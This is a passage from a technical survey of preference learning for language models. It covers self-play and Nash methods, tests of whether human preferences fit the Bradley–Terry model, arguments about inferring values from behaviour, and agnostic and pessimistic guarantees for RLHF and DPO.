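$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\Big).$$

The second average is zero for every model, which leaves only the gradient of ordinary log loss on the data. The fixed points of SPIN are therefore points where supervised training on the same examples would also stop. For models with linear log-probabilities, such a point is the KL projection of the data distribution $p$, which minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ (own derivation).

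In the earlier example of the two-sentence assistant, the best model mixes formal and informal style in 50% of its answers, while the example answers do so in only 2%. A judge shown an answer equally likely to come from either source could identify the source 74% of the time. Yet SPIN cannot improve the model, because no change to its one parameter would help (own arithmetic). If supervised training has already reached its minimum on the same data, self-play starts at a fixed point. Any further gain would have to come from supervised training having stopped early, or from other effects of finite data and imperfect optimisation.

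### What happens over rounds in experiments

In experiments, repeated rounds of training have sometimes improved language models and sometimes made them worse. The on-policy DPO run described earlier kept improving, but other results depend heavily on the method and its settings.

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with three runs per setting. They compared INPO, a standard method that imitates the mirror descent update, with their own method, DENPO. DENPO adds a term that keeps each policy near the previous one, and an opponent that targets poorly covered responses. The table gives average win rates after the third round.

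| Method | Step size | KL penalty $\beta$ | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| INPO | Standard | 0.0025 | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO | 2 times | 0.0025 | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| INPO | 4 times | 0.00125 | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| INPO | 8 times | 0.000625 | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | Standard | 0.0025 | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO | 8 times | 0.000625 | 47.9% | 55.1% |

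With the largest steps, INPO ended below the original model on all four of the paper's measures in every run. Nan and colleagues attribute this to the step size. The settings don't quite isolate its effect, since the two runs that did worst also had a smaller KL penalty. Doubling the step size alone lowered performance by about two points, which is within the variation between runs.

Misspecification is not needed to explain the drop. All the runs used the same network, and DENPO found much better policies in it with the same step size and penalty. Cyclic preferences did not cause the drop, because the training feedback came from a reward model that gives each response a single score. A closure failure could still have contributed, because a larger step moves the ideal next policy further from the current one, perhaps to a policy the network cannot represent. Testing this would require varying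 what the network can express while keeping the other settings fixed, as Shi and colleagues did when they froze half of GPT-2's layers.

Li and colleagues report a similar contrast for safety-constrained training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They deliberately chose steps large enough to make the standard method unstable, and it ended with worse safety scores than their corrected version. Both methods used the same model and the same reward and safety scores, so the difference again came from the update rule.

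Chen and colleagues tested oscillation and collapse on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score responses on several qualities. They took four responses per prompt, picked a random quality for each pair, and turned the difference in scores into a win rate. This gave 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They computed 3,000 rounds of the IPO update for each set. On cyclic preferences, the average size of the swings grew as the reference followed the policy more closely or as $\lambda/\beta$ rose. On strongly transitive preferences, the same changes made the final policy nearly deterministic.

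These runs trained no language model, and the policy could be any distribution, so a restricted policy class did not affect the results. The cycles violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, but IPO doesn't make that assumption. Picking a quality at random for each pair also creates cycles that a person with one consistent standard would not produce, so 118 is a poor guide to how common cycles are in practice.

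A model can also get worse during training without any new comparisons. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO on one fixed set of summary comparisons. At $\beta=0.05$, its win rate was 55.8% after one pass, 50.3% after two and 38.0% after four. At $\beta=0.005$, it was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four. The paper attributes the decline to overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in its implicit reward on responses that the data cover poorly. Updates that leave the class can produce the same downward curve, but data with better coverage could fix a decline caused by repeated training on old comparisons.

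## Testing whether human values lie in the model class

Comparison data can show that no reward function produces people's choices, or that the developer's class of reward functions fits those choices badly. Even when a reward function fits well, the data can't show that it represents what people value, so a failed test is more informative than a passed one.

### The triple test

Pukdee and colleagues state exactly when a set of win rates has a reward behind it. Each response $y$ to a prompt must have a positive number $h(y)$ such that, for every pair in the data,

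$$\frac{\omega(y\succ y')}{\omega(y'\succ y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}.$$

The reward is then $\log h(y)$, and the log-odds of each comparison are a difference between two rewards. Around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, every reward enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The log-odds must therefore sum to zero:

$$T = \log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}} + \log\frac{p_{CA}}{1-p_{CA}} = 0.$$

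Conversely, if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero, we can set one response's reward to zero and find the others by adding up log-odds along any path of comparisons, since every path gives the same answer. Checking loops therefore tests everything the Bradley–Terry model implies when each response can have any score (own derivation).

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Then $T = 3\log 1.5 \approx 1.22$. With $n$ labels per pair, the standard error of $T$ is about $\sqrt{12.5/n}$, which is 0.65 at 30 labels and 0.35 at 100. A test at the usual 5% level would detect this cycle 47% of the time with 30 labels per pair and 93% with 100. Transitive preferences can also fail the test. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, $T$ is about 1 (own arithmetic).

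Preference datasets for language models rarely label one pair even 30 times. Many contain only two responses per prompt, so they have no loops, and some reward reproduces any win rate strictly between 0 and 1. If a dataset has three responses per prompt but only one label per pair, the estimated log-odds are infinite. A developer can then use the same condition in another form:

$$p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} = p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC}.$$

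Under Bradley–Terry, the two possible preference cycles among three responses are equally common. The developer could sort each prompt's responses by length, for example, and count how often labellers prefer short to medium, medium to long and long to short, and how often they show the reverse cycle. If each preference in the first cycle held 60% of the time, the two cycles would appear in 21.6% and 6.4% of triples. In 200 triples, the difference would be about four standard errors, provided that different people labelled the three pairs (own derivation). This test detects only violations that go the same way across prompts.

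### How many labels a general test needs

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, built a formal test for any number of responses. With $n$ responses and $k$ labels for every pair, the smallest violation that a test can reliably detect in the worst case is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}},$$

where the size of a violation is the typical distance between the real win rates and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry model. For the 60% cycle this distance is 10 percentage points, so with three responses the formula gives about 33 labels per pair, in line with the triple test. With 100 responses, one label per pair would be enough, but that means 4,950 labels for a single prompt (own arithmetic, without constants).

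Makur and Singh treat "A against B" and "B against A" as different comparisons, because a sports team may do better at home. Annotators may likewise favour the response they see first. A test that keeps the two orders separate can detect this bias, but averaging over them could hide it.

If annotators pick the best of several responses, their choices can violate the model in many more ways. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) show in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the total size of all the sets of options under test. If the developer tests every set of two or more responses, $\sqrt d$ is about 3,200 for 20 responses and 4.7 million for 40. If the developer tests only pairs, it is 19 and 39 (own arithmetic, without constants).

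Older tests from economics, such as one by Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden, fit the model with and without one of the options and compare the estimates. Seshadri and Ugander review simulations in which these tests often rejected the model when it was correct, even in very large samples, and often accepted it when it was wrong.

### Testing by independence

Preferred and rejected responses from two independent generators always satisfy Bradley–Terry. Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that some pair of independent generators could produce any win rates that satisfy Bradley–Terry. They therefore suggest checking whether the preferred and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. They treat strong dependence, such as when the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one, as a sign that Bradley–Terry may be wrong.

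This sign is weak because the theorem does not require the developer's own data to be independent. Suppose a prompt has two responses and every comparison shows both. The chosen response then determines the rejected one, so the two are completely dependent, yet Bradley–Terry can still match any win rate between 0 and 1 with some reward gap (own example). Although passing an independence test supports Bradley–Terry, failing it reveals little. Pukdee and colleagues concede that the condition may be difficult to test in high-dimensional data such as text.

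### White's specification test

The triple test allows each response to have any score, so a developer also needs to know whether the reward class can express those scores. In the example of short, medium and long answers, people follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so $T=0$, but a reward proportional to length ranks the answers wrongly.

Halbert White's 1982 paper gives a general test for this. If the model is correct, the curvature matrix $A$ and the gradient covariance $B$ from the sandwich formula are equal, so a significant difference between them is evidence of misspecification. For a one-feature reward, with $\ell$ the difference in the feature, $\omega$ the true win rate and $\sigma$ the fitted one,

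$$B - A = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell^2\,(\omega-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)\big].$$

Positive and negative errors can cancel in this average. In the three-answer example with equal counts, $A$ is 0.439 and $B$ is 0.427, and White's test would need about 2,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A likelihood-ratio test against a model with a free score for each answer would need about 30. In the toy case with one feature out of two, $A$ and $B$ are equal, so White's test has no power (own arithmetic).

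Hausman and McFadden's comparison of estimates works well in the three-answer example. Removing the short answer lowers the fitted weight on length from 0.43 to −1, a change of about seven standard errors with 100 labels per pair (own arithmetic). But the developer has to suspect that the short answer matters before choosing such a test.

### Disagreement and the best achievable loss

A high log loss can come from a wrong model or from human disagreement, and repeated labels help to separate the two. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and labelers in a separate group did so about 77% of the time.

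If a share $p$ of people prefer one response of a pair, two people chosen at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. For an agreement rate of 73%, the best possible log loss is highest, at 0.441 nats, if every pair splits 84 to 16. It is lowest, at 0.374 nats, if people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model with a held-out loss of 0.50 nats is therefore at least 0.06 nats above the best possible loss, but one with a loss of 0.43 nats could match it or be about 0.06 nats above it (own derivation).

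That range is about thirty times the 0.0020 to 0.0025 nats of extra loss that a typical reward error of 0.1 produced in an earlier section. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether preferences are cyclic. Three responses in a cycle, each preferred to the next 84% of the time, would produce 73% agreement, and so would three unrelated pairs with ordinary reward gaps.

Two labels per pair can do more if the developer uses squared error instead of log loss. Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the labels of two people chosen independently, each 1 or 0, and let $q$ be the model's predicted win rate. Then

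$$\mathbb{E}\big[(o_1-q)(o_2-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

The noise in the two labels cancels on average, leaving the squared error of the prediction. In the toy case with one feature out of two, the average is 0.012, or a typical error of 11 percentage points. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error would be about 0.005, so the developer would probably notice the prediction error. A typical error of 3 points would take more than 100,000 pairs to detect (own derivation).

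This test works with one pair of responses per prompt and needs no estimate of the best achievable log loss. It measures total error, so the developer has to repeat it with more training data to see how much of the error remains. It also tests only how well the model predicts what people choose.

### What a passed test leaves open

Passing a test does not prove that a model is correct. With 30 labels per pair, the 60% cycle passes the triple test more than half the time, even though it violates the model.

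A test also covers only the comparisons in the data. Seshadri and Ugander note that if the data omit some sets of options, no test can do better than guessing in the worst case, because the violation may occur only in the omitted sets. Pukdee and colleagues propose *connectivity* as a measure of this risk. For any two reward functions $f$ and $g$ in the class, they take the average squared difference between $f$'s and $g$'s reward gaps on the training pairs and divide it by the variance of $f-g$ over the responses of interest. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. It is zero if two reward functions give the same gap on every training pair but not elsewhere, as happened with length and squared length when the data contained only medium and long answers.

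They computed it for four public datasets by training a linear reward on frozen features of Llama 3.1 8B, with 10,000 pairs from each dataset. They then tested every reward on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

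The two safety datasets had low connectivity and did worst, but the dataset with the highest connectivity did not do best. The experiment is evidence about transfer between datasets, but it doesn't test whether a reward can represent human preferences, because the test labels came from another reward model's scores.

Comparisons leave each prompt's reward offset undetermined, so they also can't show whether a group's average reward meets a required minimum, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* points out. A developer who promises such a minimum must set the reward's zero point some other way.

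### When a wrong account of values predicts well

A model that predicts every choice may still get people's values wrong, because choices reflect errors as well as values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models this person as enjoying boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A learner that models the goal could get all 100 days right, but small errors in its model could make its predictions less accurate than the first learner's.

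The same can happen with log loss. If the first learner gives boring work a 99% chance every day, its total loss is 5.6 nats, while the second learner's is 6.2 nats if it gives the right action a 94% chance every day (own arithmetic). A developer who selects by log loss would then choose the wrong account of the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying special attention to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100. They acknowledge that the right account might predict finer details better, but note that simple word-sequence models had long predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

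They also simulated inference about Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed noisy rationality was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she finished it, the learner attributed the whole episode to noise and returned almost to its original estimate. A learner that allowed for procrastination never became confident that she didn't care.

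More data of the right kind would help in both examples. Christiano removed the limit on data in his "easy goal inference problem", which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considered it wide open. A perfect model of the person would only let an AI imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought". He expected a full account of human errors to be about as difficult to write as a complete model of human behaviour, although simple error models had been good enough in narrow tasks.

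### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a theorem that formalizes this difficulty. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which maps any reward function to behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the person's complete behaviour $\pi$ and must find a pair $(p,R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

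Every reward function $R$ can be paired with a planner that produces the policy $\pi$, because the planner can output $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Acting cautiously doesn't help either. Everitt and colleagues showed that whatever an AI does, some reward function in the allowed range gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

We would normally reject an account in which people ignore their own values because it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether a preference for simple explanations would select the right pair. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and consider three degenerate accounts of the same behaviour:

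- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply outputs $\pi$.
- The person wants to do exactly what $\pi$ does, and acts perfectly on that wish.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what $\pi$ does, and makes the worst choice every time.

Any pair that fits can be run to produce $\pi$, so it can't be much simpler than $\pi$. Each degenerate pair takes only a few extra instructions once we have $\pi$. The complexity of all three is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest pair that fits, in any reasonable programming language.

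A similar construction reverses the true reward. Given the right pair $(p,R)$, define a planner $-p$ that flips the sign of its reward and then does what $p$ would do. The pair $(-p,-R)$ produces the same behaviour, and its complexity differs from that of $(p,R)$ by only a small constant, so simplicity fails to separate what someone wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment, recalling the last digits of a social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to give the size of each such effect, whereas in the degenerate pairs the size of the person's error never varies. Armstrong and Mindermann add that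 judgments of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, so behaviour alone doesn't determine them, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting values from behaviour.

They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a reasonable reward or planner and cannot be learned from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would determine the rest.

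#### Replies

Critics object that this last argument shows only that the right pair is complex. For the argument to work, the pair must be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If human brains do run something like a planner on something like a reward, the shortest program may generate the behaviour using the right pair. Each degenerate pair would then contain the right one plus a little extra, and simplicity would favour the right one. Defenders reply that there should then be an easy way to infer people's biases from their behaviour, and nobody has found one. This part of the argument remains unsettled, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture.

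Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. We could split the history of the universe into "no initial conditions" and "laws" that list every event, yet physicists manage to find better laws. But less depends on the choice in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two physical theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but we could use either one for prediction. Two accounts of a person's values can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI following one would do the opposite of an AI following the other.

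Critics find the reversed reward the hardest part of the argument to answer. They can say that the two extra sign flips make the reversed account slightly longer. If each extra bit halves an account's prior probability, ten extra bits would make the reversed account about 1,000 times less likely (own arithmetic). But the size of the penalty, and even which account is longer, depends on the programming language, and it would be odd for the choice of language to determine whether an AI should help people or thwart them.

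People also say what they want, but speech is behaviour too, so for any reward function, some planner would produce the same words. Someone who says "I should be exercising instead of watching television" seems to report a value and an error separately. To use that statement as evidence, a learner has to assume that people are usually sincere and know something about their own values. This assumption is reasonable, but it is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

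Convergence proofs for RLHF and DPO make the same kind of assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people are more likely to choose the response with the higher reward. If we instead assume they are more likely to choose the one with the lower reward, with the same noise, then $-r^*$ fits every comparison exactly as well as $r^*$ does under the original assumption (own derivation). Hardly anyone would dispute the usual direction, but the assumptions about the size and pattern of people's errors are much less secure. Skalse and Abate consider the real relationship between preferences and behaviour far more complex than any model in current use.

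### Can a large enough network remove the problem?

In a classic 1989 theorem, White, Kurt Hornik and Maxwell Stinchcombe proved that for any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs and any error above zero, some large enough neural network stays within that error everywhere on the set. A natural objection, then, is that a large network must contain something very close to the true reward.

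The theorem guarantees that such a network exists. It doesn't establish how large the network is, whether a given network is large enough, how much data it needs or whether training will find it. It also requires the target to be a function of the network's inputs, so adding capacity can fix some failures but not those where the target depends on information missing from the inputs.

| Failure | Does a larger network cure it? |
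|---|---|
| The reward class is too simple, such as a straight line in length | Yes, if the data vary enough to determine the right shape |
| The model never receives something people care about | No, because no function of the other inputs can replace it |
| Pooled preferences form a cycle | No, as long as each response gets a single score |
| The choice model is wrong | No, and a larger network can fit people's errors more closely |
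| People dispute what the target should be | No, because the comparisons don't decide between the targets |
| Several rewards fit equally well, or training stops early | Not by itself, because the training algorithm determines which reward it finds |

A network trained to predict the winner of each pair directly, without scores, can represent any win rates, including cyclic ones. But it provides no reward to maximise, so a developer must choose another target, such as a Nash equilibrium or a ranking by average win rate.

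More capacity can also make a failure harder to detect. In the earlier example of annotators who skim, a reward model that can't represent length may fit badly, so the developer can at least see that something is wrong. As the network grows, a good fit to the comparisons becomes weaker evidence that the choice model is right, because the network could have fitted almost any win rates.

The objection is partly right, because the linear rewards assumed in theoretical papers are much more restrictive than the networks that developers train. Evidence against a linear reward is therefore not evidence against a large network that receives the same inputs. If a proof's only doubtful assumption is that the reward is simple, using a model with more capacity is a good solution.

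### If there is no true reward

So far we have assumed that people have a fixed reward that a model class could contain. Christiano thought that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question of what the brain optimises "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. On his account, the most principled answer may be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values.

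Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence for the same conclusion. People assess their own values differently when a survey changes the order of its questions. Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about choices under risk and found that participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. If an argument changes which answer an annotator prefers, the claim that the true reward is in the model class is neither true nor false until someone specifies which preference counts.

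A developer can respond by defining the target as a procedure. For example, the target could be the share of a named population that prefers one response to another, given ten minutes to decide and access to a fact-checker. These win rates exist whether or not anyone has a fixed reward, and the tests in this section apply to them. Realizability then means that the model class can reproduce them. However, a convergence proof would show only that learning converges to agreement with that procedure, so the developer has to argue separately that the procedure is a good guide to what people value.

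On this view, some targets can still be better than others. Someone may have no fixed ranking of two essays and still clearly prefer an accurate medical answer to a dangerous one. Realizability may be a sensible assumption for the medical comparison but a meaningless one for the essays.

### A checklist of evidence

These findings should lower a reader's confidence that the intended target lies in the model class:

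- Log-odds around loops differ from zero by more than sampling error, or cycles run one way more often than the other.
- On held-out pairs with two labels each, the squared error in predicted win rates stops falling before it reaches zero as the training data grow.
- The fitted reward changes substantially when the developer drops one type of response or reweights the pairs.
- A model with more inputs, or one that predicts winners without scores, does clearly better on held-out comparisons.
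- People's choices change with the order of display, the wording of the question or the time they have to decide.
- Connectivity to the trained policy's responses is close to zero, so the tests barely cover the responses that matter.

These should raise it:

- The developer added an artificial violation, large enough to change the trained policy, to a copy of the data, and the tests detected it.
- The tests also pass on fresh comparisons of the trained policy's own responses.
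- Methods with different likely errors, such as quick comparisons, numerical ratings and choices after discussion, lead to similar rewards.
- The reward predicts choices in situations where a known bias would have a different effect, such as when the meal in the earlier example is one step away instead of three.
- People who have seen the consequences of their choices, and had time to reflect, still endorse what the reward ranks highest.

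## Guarantees that do without realizability

No test can confirm that the intended target lies in the model class, so it helps to know which theorems hold even if it doesn't. Most of them drop one assumption and keep the others. Some theorems look more permissive but still assume realizability. For example, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* also proves that the trained policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ when the prompts don't cover every direction of feature space, but this result still assumes a linear reward.

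### Best in class plus statistical error

Agnostic guarantees compare the output with the best member of the class. In preference learning, "best" can mean the lowest log loss, the fewest misranked pairs or the highest true reward, and a guarantee for one does not automatically hold for the others.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, connect log loss to ranking error, the share of comparisons in which a model's scores pick the wrong winner. Their bounds use the *minimizability gap* of a class $H$, which has one version for each loss:

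$$M(H) = \min_{h\in H}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of } h\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\min_{h\in H}\,\text{expected loss of } h \text{ on that pair}\Big].$$

The last term allows a different member of the class for every pair. The gap is therefore what the class loses by having to use one function for all pairs. With "excess" measured from the best member of the class, the bounds have the form

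$$\text{excess ranking error} + M_{\text{rank}}(H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\text{excess log loss} + M_{\log}(H)\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$.

In the earlier example of short, medium and long answers, the reward model is $\theta\times\text{length}$ and the pair counts are equal. For each pair taken alone, some $\theta$ matches the win rate, so $M_{\log}$ equals the whole approximation error of 0.141 nats. We can use $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$ for this class, because a model that misranks a pair with win rate $\omega$ has an extra ranking error of $|2\omega-1|$ and an extra log loss of at least $(2\omega-1)^2/2$. With unlimited data, the bound allows a ranking error of up to 75%. The trained model's ranking error is 37%, and no model could get below 22% (own arithmetic).

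Mohri and Zhong prove that $M_{\log}$ is zero if people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the class contains the true reward. The converse is false. If the data contain only medium and long answers, both gaps are zero and the trained model has the lowest possible error by both measures, but it ranks the worst answer, the short one, first. The gap can also be zero when the fit is poor. Suppose the detail-only reward model from the first section has its weight capped at 1, and every comparison has a true reward gap of 3. The best member is then 0.17 nats worse than the truth, but all the pairs are of one kind, so improving the fit to one never worsens the fit to another, and $M_{\log}=0$ (own arithmetic).

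### Near-identical responses and margins

Mohri and Zhong also prove that such a bound can be uninformative. Their theorem covers classes that contain the zero function, can rank any single pair either way, and have some pairs that receive nearly equal scores from every function in the class. For these classes, any $\Gamma$ that works for every data distribution must be at least 1, so the bound never rules out a ranking error of 100%.

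For instance, suppose a reward model has one weight between −1 and 1, two responses differ by 0.001 in its only feature, and everyone prefers the second response. The best weight has a log loss of 0.6926 nats, and a weight of zero has 0.6931 (own arithmetic). The zero weight is thus almost optimal by log loss, but it ties the two responses, and Mohri and Zhong's convention breaks ties in favour of the first.

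The paper argues that neural networks naturally satisfy the theorem's conditions, which is plausible if the network's scores are bounded. But elsewhere it assumes that a developer can multiply all the scores by any positive number. A class with that property can make the score gap between any pair it can rank as large as we like, so the theorem does not apply to it (own derivation).

Their remedy is to demand a margin $\gamma$ between the chosen and rejected responses. Let $u$ be the score gap in favour of the chosen response and $\Phi(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$ the usual loss. The terms of their margin bound partly cancel, which leaves

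$$\text{ranking error of } h \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(u-\gamma)\big]}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

This bound doesn't require realizability, and a developer can estimate its right side from held-out comparisons. However, the same comparisons would give the ranking error directly, and the bound is often weak. With $\gamma=1$, it allows an error of 99.9% on the near-identical pair. If people choose the better response 73% of the time and the class can express any score, the right side is at least 79%, while the lowest possible error is 27% (own arithmetic).

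SA-DPO, the method derived from this analysis, sets a larger margin when two responses differ more in meaning. On a held-out part of the UltraFeedback dataset, Llama-3-8B ranked clearly distinct pairs correctly 79.0% of the time after SA-DPO and 76.6% after DPO. On the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, it was correct 70.0% of the time after SA-DPO and 59.0% after DPO. The bound is too loose to explain the improvement, though the improvement may well be real.

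### Choosing by true reward

To compete with the best policy by true reward, a developer needs data that measure true reward. Suppose there are $K$ candidate policies, trained in any way, and people give each one $n$ independent ratings between 0 and 1 on fresh prompts. If the developer picks the policy with the highest average rating, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true reward is within

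$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2K/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the best candidate's. With 20 candidates and 1,000 ratings each, this is 0.12 at 95% confidence (own derivation, from Hoeffding's inequality).

The bound holds whether or not any candidate is close to ideal, and it doesn't involve the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that ratings average out to the true reward and that the test prompts resemble those in deployment. The developer pays for 20,000 ratings and learns only which of the 20 candidates is best. Training methods such as AuxDPO are designed to find the best policy in the whole class, but their guarantees need more assumptions.

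### An unknown link between rewards and choices

In statistics, the *link* is the function that turns a reward gap into a win rate. In the Bradley–Terry model, the link is the sigmoid. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* allows any cumulative distribution function, and the developer does not need to know which one, as long as the same link applies to every prompt and pair.

The paper's simulations include a link function that badly violates Bradley–Terry. It corresponds to a person who chooses quite reliably but, on each comparison, has a bias of 1.5 points towards one of the two responses, picked at random. A reward gap of 1 gives a 56% win rate, and a gap of 2 gives 94%. If A is one point better than B and B one point better than C, Bradley–Terry would predict from the two 56% rates that A beats C only 62% of the time (own arithmetic), not 94%.

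The paper gives three ways to fit the policy without assuming a particular link. The first alternates between improving the policy and refitting the best increasing link. The second estimates the link by smoothing the observed choices against the policy's current implicit reward gaps. The third doesn't estimate a link. It trains the policy on pairs of comparisons, so that the implicit reward gap between the first response and the second is larger in a comparison the first response won than in one it lost.

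When the link is unknown, the annotators' choices cannot determine how large the rewards are, because larger rewards and a steeper link produce the same choices. The paper therefore fixes how far the policy may move from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence, instead of fixing the penalty $\beta$. This also prevents the problem described in the section on choice models, where annotators who choose more consistently than expected push the policy further from the reference.

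The refitting method converges to the ideal policy if all its assumptions hold. The smoothing method's error falls like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for simple classes. For one richer kind of class, the paper gives rates of about $n^{-1/4}$ for smoothing and $n^{-1/12}$ for ranking. At these rates, halving the error bound would take 16 times as many comparisons with smoothing and 4,096 times as many with ranking (own arithmetic).

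All of these results assume that the policy class contains the ideal policy. The synthetic experiment satisfies this assumption because its true reward comes from a policy in the class. With 1,000 comparisons per run, DPO did worse as the link function moved away from the sigmoid, while the smoothing method did best throughout. A small test with Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern over four repetitions, though the ranking method was the most stable there. The paper presents that test as qualitative evidence only.

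The paper also covers the case where the ideal policy is outside the class. People's choices still depend only on true reward gaps, but no policy in the class has implicit rewards that match those gaps. Each of the three methods then has its own best fit, and these may differ. Bounding the policy's error would also require that any policy far from the ideal fit the preferences noticeably worse.

The three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues violates this condition. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the class is $\pi_\theta\propto(e^\theta,e^{-\theta},1)$. The KL budget fixes the size of $\theta$, so the data only have to determine its sign. If the first–third pair is ten times as common as the others, all three methods choose the positive sign, as DPO did, which makes the second response the least likely even though it is the best (own arithmetic). Preferences in this example follow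 the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so allowing other link functions cannot help.

### Preferences without a reward

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Rémi Munos and colleagues (2023) replace the scalar reward with a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer. They then look for an equilibrium policy, one that no opponent can beat after counting both sides' KL penalties. For tabular policies and a known preference model, they prove that their algorithm's last policy converges to this equilibrium.

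In the earlier example of bold, safe and plain responses, a Bradley–Terry reward ranked the safe response first when plain ones were common in the data, even though the bold response beat both others. A preference model that can represent each pair separately learns the same win rates regardless of how often each pair appears, as long as every pair appears in the data. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the bold response.

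The guarantee also weakens gradually as the estimated win rates become less accurate. No opponent scores above one half against the estimated equilibrium under the estimated win rates, so if every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true win rate, none scores above $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ under the true ones. With an error of 5 percentage points, the strongest opponent scores at most 55%, after penalties (own derivation). This bound requires accurate win rates against every response an opponent might use, so low average error on the training pairs is not enough.

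The earlier problem returns if the preference model has restricted capacity, because the model's best fit then depends on which pairs are common. Methods that skip the preference model place the requirement on the policy class instead. Nan and colleagues, for instance, require the policy class to contain the equilibrium and to be closed under the update.

Within that setting, the paper's method, ENPO, removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ described earlier. It trains a separate explorer policy to find responses that expose the current policy's weaknesses. A more demanding version, BENPO, has total regret that grows only like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, but it relies on optimisation steps that the paper assumes a developer can carry out exactly.

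The equilibrium does not depend on how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the earlier population, where 60% of people slightly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B, it would favour A, although B was better on average.

### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

Pessimistic methods lower a response's score when the data contain little evidence about it, much as the cautious distributional models lowered the scores of responses that people disagree about.

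PEPO, from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), uses an ensemble to avoid over-optimization. It splits the comparisons into $L$ parts and trains a cautious version of DPO on each. It then adjusts the members' probabilities to a common scale, and the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest adjusted value, so a response keeps a high probability only if every member gives it a high value.

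For finite sets of prompts $X$ and responses $A$, and rewards between 0 and $R$, Barla and colleagues bound the shortfall of PEPO from any policy $\pi$. Apart from constants and some logarithms, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,e^{R}\,|X|\,|A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},\qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)},$$

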